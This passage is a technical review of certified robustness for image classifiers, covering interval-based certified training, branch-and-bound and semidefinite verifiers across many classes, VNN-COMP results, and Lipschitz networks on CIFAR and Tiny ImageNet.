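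On Tiny ImageNet, however, the newer methods regain their lead over the older ones. MTL-IBP's highest certified accuracy is 8.5 points above that of the better older method, compared with 5.6 in *CTBENCH*, so the progress was real and better tuning increased it. The general conclusion of both studies, that tuning shrinks the reported progress, fits the larger radius better. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the highest certified accuracies of the four methods all lie between 34.8% and 35.7%, and the combined front includes IBP and CROWN-IBP networks.

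The new results also exceed AD-CERT's certified accuracy of 28.19%, without using a teacher, but CC-DIST's distilled network (43.78% standard and 27.88% certified accuracy) still dominates the SABR network in the middle of the front. Nobody has yet run the same search on a distillation method.

### What the better settings have in common

The best settings all weaken the influence of the intervals. The best λ for SABR was 0.001 or 0.002. The best α for MTL-IBP was about 0.001, compared with 0.01 in the original work and 0.05 in *CTBENCH*. Both values are at or near the lower limit of the search range, so even smaller ones might do better.

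With parameters this small, both methods come close to adversarial training. The search compensated with stronger attacks and larger regions. The best MTL-IBP networks were trained with a radius about 1.3 times the test radius, a further setting of about 2.3 that widened the attack, and seven attack steps, compared with one in the original work.

The same thing happened to IBP. Earlier interval training ended with a weight κ of at most 1/2 on the clean loss. In the three IBP networks in the table, κ ends between 0.87 and 0.93, so the interval loss has a weight of only 7% to 13%. This is nearly MTL-IBP, except that it uses the clean image instead of an attacked one, so the remaining gap of almost 9 points in certified accuracy is largely due to the attack.

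### Tuning on the test images

Both studies chose their settings on the same images they used for the final results, as most earlier work had done. The search ran 300 trials per method and trained each network only once, so some networks will look good partly by luck.

Kaulen and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10 by repeating the search with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning. The fronts were worse for every method at ε = 2/255 and worse almost everywhere at 8/255. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well certified networks generalise. If the networks trained on only the other four fifths, part of the drop comes from having less data. They did not run this check on Tiny ImageNet, so the 30.67% there is probably somewhat optimistic too.

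### CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet under like conditions

*CTBENCH* used the same codebase, basic architecture and verifier throughout, so its results allow a fairer comparison between datasets than figures from separate papers. Certified accuracy is the product of three factors: the network's accuracy with ordinary training, the share of that accuracy that remains after certified training, and the share of the remaining correct predictions that the verifier proves robust. With ordinary training, the CNN7 reaches 91.27% on CIFAR-10 and 47.96% on Tiny ImageNet. The table gives the other two factors, with CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 and Tiny ImageNet at 1/255.

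| Method | Standard ÷ ordinary, CIFAR-10 | Standard ÷ ordinary, Tiny ImageNet | Certified ÷ standard, CIFAR-10 | Certified ÷ standard, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 74% | 56% | 83% | 74% |
| CROWN-IBP | 74% | 59% | 84% | 78% |
| SABR | 85% | 64% | 82% | 69% |
| TAPS | 82% | 60% | 82% | 75% |
| STAPS | 84% | 64% | 83% | 73% |
| MTL-IBP | 86% | 75% | 82% | 77% |

The ratio of certified to standard accuracy is 5 to 13 points lower on Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 for every method. This drop is modest, considering that certifying an image requires 199 positive margins instead of nine. If the MTL-IBP network had kept its CIFAR-10 ratio on Tiny ImageNet, its certified accuracy would have been 29.4% instead of 27.7%. Most of the fall from 64.4% on CIFAR-10 comes from the network's lower standard accuracy, and most of that decrease also occurs with ordinary training.

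The smaller radius on Tiny ImageNet should make proofs easier, so something else must be pushing the ratio down. The number of classes may contribute, but each image also has four times as many pixel values for the adversary to change, and each class has a tenth of the training images, which tends to leave smaller margins on test images. The table doesn't show how much of the drop comes from each cause. It does show roughly how limited the problem is, since certification has not collapsed despite requiring a proof for so many margins.

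The ratio of certified to ordinary accuracy also depends on where a network lies on its Pareto front. Among the SABR networks of Kaulen and colleagues on Tiny ImageNet, it ranges from 55% to 71%, a wider spread than the drop between datasets for any method in the table. Tuning also affects the comparison between datasets. In *CTBENCH*, MTL-IBP's ratio was 71% on CIFAR-10 and 58% on Tiny ImageNet. For the networks from the automatic search, the figures are 71% and 64%, so about half of the apparent difference came from poorer settings on Tiny ImageNet.

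### The distance from ordinary training

The best interval-based network on Tiny ImageNet now labels 39.75% of clean images correctly and is provably robust on 30.67%. The CNN7 in *CTBENCH* reached 47.96% standard accuracy with ordinary training, so certified training still lowers standard accuracy by about 8 points, or about 6 for the SABR network at the left end of its Pareto front. The comparison is approximate because the two groups used different code and training settings.

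Adversarial training of the same architecture loses much less standard accuracy. In *CTBENCH*, it reached 46.78% standard accuracy, about 1 point below ordinary training, and 33.16% accuracy under AutoAttack. The verifier failed to certify any of the first ten test images for that network. Its true robust accuracy can't be higher than 33.16%, which is only 2.5 points above the best certified accuracy from certified training. Most of the accuracy that certified training still loses on Tiny ImageNet is therefore on unperturbed images.

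With ordinary training, the CNN7 mislabels more than half of the test images in Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. No training loss that also targets robustness is likely to make the same network much more accurate.

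## Verifying a trained network against every wrong class

The best training losses for Tiny ImageNet need only one interval pass and one attack per image, however many classes there are. To certify an image, though, a verifier has to prove that the margins against all 199 wrong classes stay positive over the whole box. A low fused loss can't replace those proofs because few images meet its threshold. A network that labels 4,000 of the 10,000 test images correctly leaves almost 800,000 margins to check, compared with 76,500 for a CIFAR-10 network that labels 8,500 correctly.

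To prove that a network is robust on an image, a verifier must rule out every wrong label, whereas a single perturbed image that receives any wrong label is a counterexample. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe how VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, defines its robustness tasks in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each task lists the other classes the network might predict as alternatives, and the verifier must either find an input for which one alternative holds or prove that no such input exists.

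A targeted verifier handles one wrong class at a time and tries to prove that the true class's margin over that class is always positive. If every wrong class needed a full search, Tiny ImageNet would require 199 searches per image.

### Ruling out the easy classes

Verifiers avoid most of these searches by trying the cheapest tools first:

1. An attack such as PGD looks for a counterexample. If it finds one, the image is not robust and no proof is needed.
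2. Interval or linear bounds give a lower bound on every margin. Any class with a positive bound is finished, because a valid bound stays valid.
3. The slow search runs only on the remaining classes.

In *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026), the verifier α,β-CROWN used only its PGD attack, before any slow search, to solve every vulnerable case it could solve on four sets of CIFAR and Tiny ImageNet networks.

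The two-layer network from the first section illustrates the second step. If the radius increases from 1 to 1.2, x₁ ranges from 0.8 to 3.2 and x₂ from −0.2 to 2.2, so h₁ lies between 0.6 and 5.4 and h₂ between 0 and 3.4. Interval bounds show that m₃ = h₁ + h₂ + 1 is at least 1.6, which rules out class 3. For m₂ = h₁ − h₂ + 1, intervals give a lower bound of −1.8 and backward linear bounds give −0.1, so neither rules out class 2.

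Published results report how many images each stage settles, which is only indirect evidence of how many wrong classes it rules out. About nine in ten of the Tiny ImageNet images that De Palma and colleagues certified needed only interval bounds or CROWN, so these low-compute methods ruled out all 199 wrong classes for those images.

### Branch and bound

Linear bounds are loose because of the unstable ReLUs, where a straight line has to stand in for a bent one. Branch and bound removes the bends one at a time. For a margin that is still open, the program works as follows:

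1. It picks an unstable ReLU and creates two subproblems. In one, the ReLU's input is at least zero, and in the other it is at most zero. The ReLU is linear in both.
2. It computes a new lower bound on the margin in each subproblem.
3. It drops every subproblem with a positive bound and splits the others again.

The margin is proved when no subproblems are left. If splitting continues until every ReLU is linear, the program can solve each piece exactly, so the method is complete. But 20 unstable ReLUs allow about a million combinations, and image networks can have thousands of unstable ReLUs, so the method is practical only if most branches end early.

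In the example, the second hidden neuron is the only unstable one. If z₂ ≥ 0, then h₂ = z₂ and m₂ = 2x₂ + 1, which is at least 0.6. If z₂ ≤ 0, then h₂ = 0 and m₂ = x₁ + x₂ + 1, which is at least 1.6. Both bounds are positive, so a single split certifies an image that linear bounds had failed to certify.

The bound of 1.6 is lower than it needs to be. It comes from the point (0.8, −0.2), where z₂ = 1, although this branch allows only z₂ ≤ 0. Ordinary bound propagation cannot use such a condition. Earlier verifiers passed it to a linear programming solver, which is slow and hard to run on a graphics card.

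Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, build the condition into the bound with a multiplier β ≥ 0. Since z₂ ≤ 0 in this branch, adding βz₂ can only lower the margin:

m₂ ≥ m₂ + βz₂ = (1 + β)x₁ + (1 − β)x₂ + 1

With β = 0 the lower bound is 1.6 as before, and with β = 1 it becomes 2x₁ + 1, which is at least 2.6, the true minimum in the branch. Every non-negative β gives a valid bound, so the program can improve β with a few gradient steps and stop at any time. It tunes the slope α of the lower line at each unstable ReLU in the same way, hence the name α,β-CROWN.

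Wang and colleagues report that their method is up to three orders of magnitude faster than branch and bound with linear programming on common CIFAR-10 tests. The computation also suits graphics cards, and according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), the program can process tens of thousands of subproblems at once. MN-BaB and OVAL, the verifiers behind many of the Tiny ImageNet results, also use branch and bound but compute their bounds differently. MN-BaB, for instance, adds constraints that link several neurons.

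The number of classes affects how many margins enter this search. The time each search takes depends on the unstable ReLUs and on how far the margin's true minimum lies above zero, so the search for one hard class can take longer than the searches for the other 198 combined.

### Time limits

A search can run almost indefinitely, so researchers set a time limit and count an image as uncertified if the search reaches it. On Tiny ImageNet, limits have ranged from 30 minutes per image in the MTL-IBP work to 100 seconds in the main VNN-COMP benchmark of 2026 (200 seconds in 2022). Kaulen allowed α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds in a separate set of tests for the competition. Certified accuracy therefore depends partly on the time limit and the hardware.

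### CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet in VNN-COMP

VNN-COMP has included networks for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet since 2022. The 2026 competition kept two residual networks for CIFAR-100 and one for Tiny ImageNet. Each has eight residual blocks, and the larger CIFAR-100 network is almost a standard ResNet-18. The radius is 1/255 for all three.

According to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), the α,β-CROWN team trained these networks on a weighted sum of the CROWN-IBP and adversarial losses. MTL-IBP used a similar sum a year later, with IBP in place of CROWN-IBP.

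| Network | Parameters | ReLUs | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified by CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, medium | 2.5 million | 55,460 | 54.57% | 40.42% | 29.08% |
| CIFAR-100, large | 3.8 million | 286,820 | 53.24% | 39.31% | 29.89% |
| Tiny ImageNet, medium | 3.6 million | 172,296 | 35.04% | 21.85% | 13.51% |

The parameter counts come from the 2026 report. The 2022 report gives 10.1, 15.2 and 14.4 million, which are four times as large. A 32-bit number takes four bytes, so the older figures are probably file sizes in megabytes.

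The benchmark uses 100 random images for each CIFAR-100 network and 200 for the Tiny ImageNet network. The team removed images that plain CROWN could verify and kept about 18% with known adversarial examples to catch verifiers that wrongly claim a proof. The results therefore measure success on the harder images, not certified accuracy. The table shows the five tools that solved the most cases.

| Tool | CIFAR-100: proved | CIFAR-100: counterexample | CIFAR-100: unsolved | Tiny ImageNet: proved | Tiny ImageNet: counterexample | Tiny ImageNet: unsolved |
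|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 127 | 33 | 40 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vibecheck | 125 | 33 | 42 | 139 | 39 | 22 |
| NeuralSAT | 104 | 33 | 63 | 100 | 36 | 64 |
| Bright | 89 | 33 | 78 | 104 | 36 | 60 |
| PyRAT | 88 | 31 | 81 | 75 | 35 | 90 |

Ladner and colleagues count timeouts and runs that ended without an answer together as unsolved cases. No tool received a penalty for a wrong answer on either benchmark. Vibecheck, which nearly matched α,β-CROWN, is a new verifier that its developers built in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code.

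The two leading tools solved about 89% of cases with 200 classes and about 80% with 100. The networks differ in other ways, so this doesn't mean that extra classes help. But a good verifier could still solve most cases with 199 margins per image, even with a limit of 100 seconds.

Certified accuracy can be roughly estimated if the chosen images are typical of those that PGD cannot attack successfully and CROWN cannot verify. On Tiny ImageNet, such images make up 8.3% of the test set. α,β-CROWN verified 139 of the roughly 160 in the benchmark, which would raise certified accuracy from 13.5% to about 21%. The same calculation gives about 37% for the CIFAR-100 networks. The Tiny ImageNet estimate is close to the 21.85% upper bound from PGD but far below the 30.67% of the best MTL-IBP network, so better training could raise certified accuracy much more than a better verifier could.

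The competition also includes VGG16, a network for full-size ImageNet with 138 million parameters and 1,000 classes. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 cases for this network. Some cases let the adversary change only one pixel and others let it change all 150,528 pixel values, so the result shows that the program can run at this size but gives little information about certified accuracy.

### Which networks run out of time

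Kaulen's tests for the 2026 competition are better for measuring timeouts because they began with every test image. Kaulen trained six seven-layer networks with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images per network. The last column gives timeouts as a percentage of the images that were certified or timed out, since vulnerable and misclassified images can't be certified.

| Dataset and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Timeouts among possible certificates |
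|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide CNN7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 | 19.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 | 3.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide CNN7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 | 3.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CNN7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 | 7.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | wide CNN7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 | 12.4% |

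CIFAR-10 at 2/255 had more timeouts than Tiny ImageNet, even after allowing for its higher accuracy, which suggests that the number of classes was not the main cause. Width made a large difference at the two smaller radii, and the networks trained for 8/255 rarely timed out. Training for a large radius relies more on intervals, which leaves fewer unstable ReLUs to split.

On the ordinary Tiny ImageNet network, the 236 images that timed out alone took about 66 hours of computation. Even if all of them were robust, certified accuracy would rise only from 27.81% to 30.17%.

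For the competition, Kaulen chose 60 of these cases, including 18 that had timed out and 18 that had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds. With six minutes per case on average, α,β-CROWN solved 38, Vibecheck 33 and NeuralSAT 20. The competition does not break these results down by dataset.

### One semidefinite program instead of K − 1

Looping over the classes is a more serious problem for verifiers that need many minutes to bound even one margin, such as those based on semidefinite programming (SDP). SDP often gives tighter bounds than linear methods but takes far more computation. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (Boyer, Rambour and colleagues, 2026) replaces the K − 1 programs for an image with one.

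SDP verifiers start by writing the ReLU without separate cases. If z is the input and h the output, then h = ReLU(z) is equivalent to

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h(h − z) = 0

The problem is hard because the last condition multiplies neuron values together. Let v be a vector that holds the number 1 and all the neuron values, and let P = vvᵀ be the matrix of all products of its entries. Every condition is linear in P, so the remaining difficulty is the requirement that P equal vvᵀ for some v. A semidefinite program replaces this requirement with two weaker ones, that P has no negative eigenvalues and that its first entry is 1. This allows more matrices, so the minimum cannot rise and is a valid lower bound on the margin.

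In earlier SDP verifiers, the quantity to minimise was a single margin, which meant a new program for each wrong class. Boyer and colleagues let the program choose the class. They add a selector βᵢ for each wrong class i (unrelated to the multipliers in α,β-CROWN) and minimise

fₜ(x) − Σ βᵢfᵢ(x), with each βᵢ either 0 or 1 and Σ βᵢ = 1

Exactly one selector equals 1, so the sum is the logit of one wrong class. Their theorem states that the optimum of this single problem equals the smallest of the K − 1 separate optima:

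min over x and β of ( fₜ(x) − Σ βᵢfᵢ(x) ) = min over i ≠ t of ( min over x of mᵢ(x) )

For any fixed image x, the minimum over β selects the wrong class with the largest logit, which has the smallest margin at x. Minimising over x then gives the right-hand side, because the order of two minimisations doesn't matter. In the two-layer example with radius 1.2, the separate optima are 0.6 for class 2 and 2.6 for class 3. The single problem has its optimum at β₂ = 1, where the value is also 0.6.

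The theorem concerns the exact problems, which are too hard to solve. In the relaxed version, the selectors can take fractional values, and the products βᵢh become separate entries of the matrix. With only the same ReLU constraints, the single relaxation can't be tighter than the worst of the separate ones, because setting βᵢ = 1 recovers any solution for class i. The single program therefore needs extra constraints. Boyer and colleagues add several families, including βᵢβⱼ = 0 for two different classes and a condition that pushes the selected class to have the largest wrong logit. Since they solve only one program per image, they can also include more of the general-purpose constraints that earlier methods had to limit.

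### Discarding classes and neurons

Some selectors are unnecessary. Suppose that verifiers have already computed a lower bound Lᵢ and an upper bound Uᵢ on each logit. Class i is dominated, and the program can discard it, if some other wrong class j satisfies

Uᵢ ≤ Lⱼ

Class j then scores at least as high as class i everywhere in the box, so the margin over j is never larger than the margin over i. Proving the margin over j therefore also proves the margin over i. Unlike ruling out a class with quickly computed bounds, this rule works even when neither margin has been proved yet.

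The rule can miss dominated classes because it bounds the logits separately. In the two-layer network with radius 1, f₂ = h₁ + h₂ is never smaller than f₃ = h₁ − h₂, but interval bounds give U₃ = 5 and L₂ = 1, so the rule keeps class 3. Bounding the difference f₂ − f₃ = 2h₂ would remove it. Gowal and colleagues made the same improvement to the margins, but comparing every pair of classes takes more work.

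A second reduction removes stable neurons. A ReLU whose input is always negative outputs zero, and earlier SDP methods already removed it. Boyer and colleagues also remove ReLUs whose input is always positive. Such a neuron copies its input, so they can replace it with a linear expression in the neurons of earlier layers. They leave the last hidden layer alone because its neurons appear in the quantity to minimise.

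To keep the program manageable, SDP verifiers use a chain of smaller matrices, each covering two consecutive layers. Replacing a neuron with an expression from earlier layers creates cross-layer products that no matrix covers. Boyer and colleagues bound these products with linear inequalities, which makes the program smaller but the relaxation looser.

If two consecutive layers have a and a′ active stable neurons and u and u′ unstable ones, their square matrix shrinks from 1 + a + a′ + u + u′ rows to 1 + u + u′. With 40 active and 30 unstable neurons in each layer, it shrinks from 141 rows to 61 and has about a fifth as many entries. In tests on a small MNIST network, the pruning cut the new method's running time by more than 60% when active neurons outnumbered unstable ones by at least 1.5 to 1. The pruning also reduced the number of images certified in those tests.

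### Results on three small networks

Boyer and colleagues tested three adversarially trained, fully connected networks. Two classify MNIST digits, one with layers of 100 neurons and a radius of 0.026, the other with layers of 200 neurons and a radius of 0.015. The third classifies CIFAR-100 images, with a radius of 0.001. From the first ten images of each class, they tried to certify those that the network labelled correctly. The table compares the new method with two targeted ones. One, the layer-based method, uses the chain of smaller matrices, and the other adds some of the extra constraints that tighten the relaxation.

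| Network | Single program | Targeted, extra constraints | Targeted, layer-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 9x100, certified | 25 of 96 | 41 of 96 | 41 of 96 |
| MNIST 9x100, time per image | 5,896 s | 3,699 s | 559 s |
| MNIST 9x200, certified | 71 of 100 | 56 of 100 | 56 of 100 |
| MNIST 9x200, time per image | 5,054 s | 12,184 s | 906 s |
| CIFAR-100, certified | 121 of 139 | – | – |
| CIFAR-100, time per image | 2,091 s | 92,776 s (one image) | 72,136 s (one image) |

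With ten classes, the case for a single program is weak. The single program certified more images on the 9x200 MNIST network but fewer on the other, and the layer-based method was 6 to 11 times faster on both. The better result on the 9x200 network is probably due largely to the extra constraints, because the single program used 60% of one large family of them, while the targeted method could use only 10%.

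With 100 classes, using a single program for all the wrong classes saves a lot of time. At 35 minutes per image, the 139 images take about 81 hours, while the faster targeted method would need about 116 days if its one image was typical. But if the 92,776 seconds covered all 99 wrong classes, each targeted program took only about 940 seconds, less than half of the single program's 2,091. A targeted verifier would therefore be slightly faster if it first used quick bounds to rule out all but two wrong classes. Boyer and colleagues used α,β-CROWN to bound the neurons before solving the SDP, so they could have computed such bounds, but they don't report how many classes these could have ruled out.

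They also compare their method only with other SDP verifiers, so it is unclear whether the single program proves anything on CIFAR-100 that branch and bound can't. α,β-CROWN might certify many of the same images in seconds. Wang and colleagues found in 2021 that their method certified more images than a leading SDP verifier in about a thousandth of the time.

The certified share of 87% also overstates the result, because it counts only the 139 images out of 1,000 that the network labelled correctly. Its standard accuracy on the sample was 13.9% and its certified accuracy 12.1%. CROWN alone certified more than 29% on the CIFAR-100 networks in VNN-COMP, at nearly four times the radius. Those networks are convolutional and far more accurate, and SDP methods have not yet been shown to handle networks of that size.

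### How the time grows with the number of classes

To isolate the effect of the number of classes, K, Boyer and colleagues merged three datasets of small greyscale images (letters and digits, Japanese characters, and clothing) into one with 67 classes. They trained networks on 5, 20, 50 and 67 of the classes and timed both kinds of verifier on one image per class at a radius of 0.01. The targeted method took much longer as the number of classes grew, while the single program's time stayed roughly constant. This is the clearest evidence for their approach, since the type of image hardly changes.

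The running time of the layer-based targeted method should grow linearly with the number of classes K, not exponentially as they describe, because the method solves K − 1 programs of about the same size. Between 5 and 67 classes, the time should therefore rise by a factor of 16.5. Their results don't support exponential growth either. From the 9x200 MNIST network to CIFAR-100, the number of wrong classes rises 11-fold, while the time rises 80-fold for the layer-based method and less than 8-fold for the other targeted method. The networks and images also differ, so neither figure measures the effect of K alone, but the 11-fold rise expected from linear growth lies between them.

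The single program's running time may not stay constant beyond 67 classes. Each class that the dominance rule doesn't remove adds a row and a column to the last matrix, and some of the extra constraints apply to every ordered pair of wrong classes. There are about 4,300 such pairs with 67 classes, 39,000 with Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes and almost a million with ImageNet's 1,000. The dominance rule might remove most of these pairs, depending on how tight the logit bounds are. Boyer and colleagues mention ImageNet as a motivation, but did not test on it or on Tiny ImageNet.

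They suggest using the single program inside branch and bound, which usually handles one class at a time. Each split makes a ReLU stable, so pruning would shrink the program as the search goes deeper. However, the first bound takes 35 minutes on a small network, which would leave little time for splitting within the time limits now common on Tiny ImageNet.

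## Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing

Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing have both produced certificates on full-size ImageNet without propagating bounds for each image. A Lipschitz network has a known limit on how fast its outputs can change as the input changes, so one ordinary forward pass is enough to certify a prediction. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. Both methods mostly certify robustness to ℓ2 perturbations, so their certified accuracies are not directly comparable with the ℓ∞ results on the same datasets.

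The ℓ2 norm of a perturbation is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Limiting this norm restricts the permitted images to a ball around the original instead of a box. At a radius of 36/255, the smallest in common use, an adversary can change one pixel value by 36 brightness steps, or all 12,288 values of a Tiny ImageNet image by about a third of a step each. The ℓ∞ box at 1/255 lets every value change by up to one full step, so neither set contains the other. A ball would need a radius of √12,288/255, or about 111/255, to contain the whole box.

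### A certified radius from two logits

A function f has Lipschitz constant C if its output never moves more than C times as far as its input:

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ C‖δ‖ for all x and δ

where ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean length of δ. Suppose that a perturbation δ changes the logits by a vector v. The margin over class i then changes by vₜ − vᵢ. For a given length of v, this difference is largest when the two logits move by equal amounts in opposite directions and the others stay put, which makes it √2 times the length of v. The margin can therefore fall by at most √2·C‖δ‖, and it stays positive as long as

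‖δ‖ < mᵢ/(√2·C)

The runner-up class has the smallest margin and sets the limit for all of them:

certified radius = (largest logit − second-largest logit)/(√2·C)

With C = 1, a certificate at 36/255 requires a gap of about 0.2 between the top two logits.

The number of classes hardly affects certification time, because the same constant C limits all K − 1 margins. C depends only on the weights, so it needs to be computed only once, after training. Each image then needs one forward pass and a comparison of the two largest logits. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, certified all 50,000 ImageNet validation images in less than a minute. De Palma's verification runs on downscaled ImageNet took more than 200 hours.

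A slightly more detailed formula gives larger radii. Let C′ be the Lipschitz constant of the network up to its last hidden layer. The margin over class i then has its own constant,

Cᵢ = ‖wₜ − wᵢ‖ · C′

and the certified radius is the smallest value of mᵢ/Cᵢ. This requires a distance between every pair of rows in the last weight matrix, or 499,500 distances for 1,000 classes, but again only once.

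In the two-layer example used earlier, the first layer multiplies the length of every vector by √2, and the ReLU never increases distances. For class 2, wₜ − w₂ is (1, −1), which also has length √2, so C₂ = √2 · √2 = 2. The margin over class 2 at x₀ is 3, which gives a radius of 3/2 = 1.5. The radius for class 3 is 2.5, so the certified radius is the smaller value, 1.5. This is exact, since the logits of classes 1 and 2 are equal at (2, −0.5), which is 1.5 from x₀. The simpler formula with √2 gives only 0.61 for the same network.

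### Keeping the constant small

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard, so programs multiply the constants of the layers to get an upper bound. In an ordinary network this bound is too large to be useful. Twenty layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of about a million, which shrinks the certified radius by the same factor.

Most Lipschitz networks therefore use layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1. If these layers shrink vectors, however, the training gradients fade as they travel back through the network. Orthogonal matrices avoid this because they preserve the length of every vector. These networks also often replace ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, with MaxMin, which sorts the values of each pair of neurons and keeps both.

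Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, build orthogonal layers from an unconstrained matrix V with fewer columns than rows:

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

This matrix negates the component of a vector in the column space of V and leaves the rest unchanged, so it is orthogonal whatever values V takes during training. Earlier constructions used iterative approximations, and Lai and colleagues observed that one of them could lose orthogonality during training. Losing orthogonality matters more here than an inaccurate loss did in certified training, because a certificate computed with too small a Lipschitz constant is invalid.

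LiResNet, the architecture of Hu and colleagues, controls the Lipschitz constant through the training loss instead. They wanted deeper networks, which normally need residual blocks. Such a block adds the output of a small subnetwork g to its input x, giving x + g(x). The usual bound on its Lipschitz constant is 1 plus the constant of g. The block reaches this bound only if x and g(x) can point in the same direction when g stretches x the most, which is unlikely in many dimensions. In LiResNet, g is a single convolution, and the activation comes after the block. The whole block is then equivalent to one convolution, whose Lipschitz constant can be estimated accurately.

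On CIFAR-100, increasing the number of these blocks from 6 to 18 raised certified accuracy from 37.2% to 38.0%. The certified accuracy of a plain convolutional network fell from 36.5% with 6 blocks to 35.0% with 12, and the network failed to train with 18.

### Orthogonal rows for every class

Certification takes no longer with more classes, but the networks become harder to train, partly because of the last layer. If this layer is orthogonal like the others, its weight matrix has one row per class, and each row has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others.

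Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*, argue that keeping the rows of the last layer perpendicular makes classes interfere with each other. Training can raise a class's logit only by turning its row, and the other rows must then turn too to stay perpendicular. Learning about one class therefore means forgetting something about the others, and with K classes each row must stay perpendicular to K − 1 others. The argument is a little too strong, because if the layer has more features than classes, a row could also turn towards a direction that no other row uses. But the more classes there are, the fewer unused directions remain.

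Their remedy, last-layer normalisation, keeps every row at length 1 but lets it point anywhere. The network before the last layer has a constant of 1, so the certified radius is the smallest value of

mᵢ/‖wₜ − wᵢ‖

Perpendicular rows of length 1 are √2 apart, which recovers the earlier formula. Without the constraint, the rows of similar classes can be closer together.

Singla and colleagues tested this on eight networks with 5 to 40 layers. On CIFAR-100, normalisation raised standard accuracy by 1.1 to 4.8 points and certified accuracy at 36/255 by 1.7 to 4.7 points. It brought no significant gain on CIFAR-10. The two datasets differ mainly in the number of classes and of images per class, so the comparison supports their explanation fairly well, although they did not measure forgetting. LiResNet and BRONet, the network of Lai and colleagues, both use the technique.

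### A loss that acts on all the competing classes

Hu and colleagues found a second problem in the training loss they had started from, known as GloRo. It adds one artificial class to the network, whose logit is the highest value that any wrong class could reach within the radius:

max over i ≠ t of ( fᵢ(x) + εCᵢ )

Training pushes this logit down, but each step affects only one wrong class, the strongest competitor to the predicted class. With many classes, another may become the strongest competitor as soon as the first one's score falls, and training has to start again on that one.

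During the first 100 epochs on Tiny ImageNet, the most threatening class changed from one epoch to the next for more than 30% of the images, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10.

Their EMMA loss (efficient margin maximization) lowers the margins of all the wrong classes at once:

L = log(1 + Σ exp(−(mᵢ − aᵢ))), where aᵢ is mᵢ limited to the range from 0 to εCᵢ

Suppose that εCᵢ is 0.2 for three wrong classes with margins of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.5. The first class already beats the true one, so the loss leaves its margin at −0.1 and training focuses first on correcting the mistake. The second margin is positive but too small for a certificate, so the loss sets it to 0. The third is large enough for a certificate, and the loss reduces it to 0.3, the least it could be anywhere in the ball. The optimiser treats each aᵢ as a constant, because otherwise the second margin would cancel out of the formula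 and provide no gradient.

The table shows the change when EMMA replaces TRADES, a variant of the GloRo loss, at a radius of 36/255.

| Dataset | Classes | Certified accuracy, plain network | Certified accuracy, LiResNet | Standard accuracy, LiResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | +0.4 points | +0.1 points | +0.8 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | +1.0 points | +0.5 points | −3.6 points |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | +0.8 points | +1.5 points | −2.2 points |

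The gain in certified accuracy is larger with 100 or 200 classes than with ten, as Hu and colleagues expected. But standard accuracy falls on the same two datasets, so part of the gain may come from trading standard accuracy for certified accuracy. The 1.5-point figure is also uncertain, because results in the paper's appendix differ by only 1.2 points.

### The same task with 100 to 1,000 classes

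Hu and colleagues also ran an experiment that isolates the effect of the number of classes better than any comparison between datasets. They put the 1,000 ImageNet classes in random order and trained LiResNets on the first 100, the first 200 and so on, at an ℓ2 radius of 1, keeping the resolution, architecture and number of images per class essentially the same.

Between 100 and 1,000 classes, an ordinarily trained LiResNet lost about 10% of accuracy, while the certifiably trained networks lost about 30% in both standard and certified accuracy. The larger subsets contain more images in total, so a shortage of training data can't explain the larger drop. Even with the EMMA loss, the extra classes therefore hurt certified training much more than ordinary training.

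Their tentative explanation is that a robust network has to keep images with different labels at least 2ε apart. With more classes there are more boundaries, and it is harder to keep all of them away from real images. This would apply to any method that certifies robustness, but they tested it only on Lipschitz networks.

### LipNeXt on Tiny ImageNet

Lipschitz networks stayed small for years because orthogonal convolutions take so much computation and memory. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) removes the convolutions. It proves that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves the norm of its input only if its filter has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. The network therefore shifts some channels by one position in each direction and mixes channels with orthogonal matrices.

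It also trains these matrices directly. Each step multiplies the current matrix by exp(A), where A is a small matrix with Aᵀ = −A, so the result is always orthogonal. A matrix exponential takes a lot of computation, but because the steps are small, a few terms of its series, such as I + A + A²/2, are usually enough. Once per epoch, the program resets the matrix to the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error.

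The table shows their Tiny ImageNet results alongside those they list for earlier networks. None of these networks was trained on generated images. SLL and Sandwich are earlier types of Lipschitz layer.

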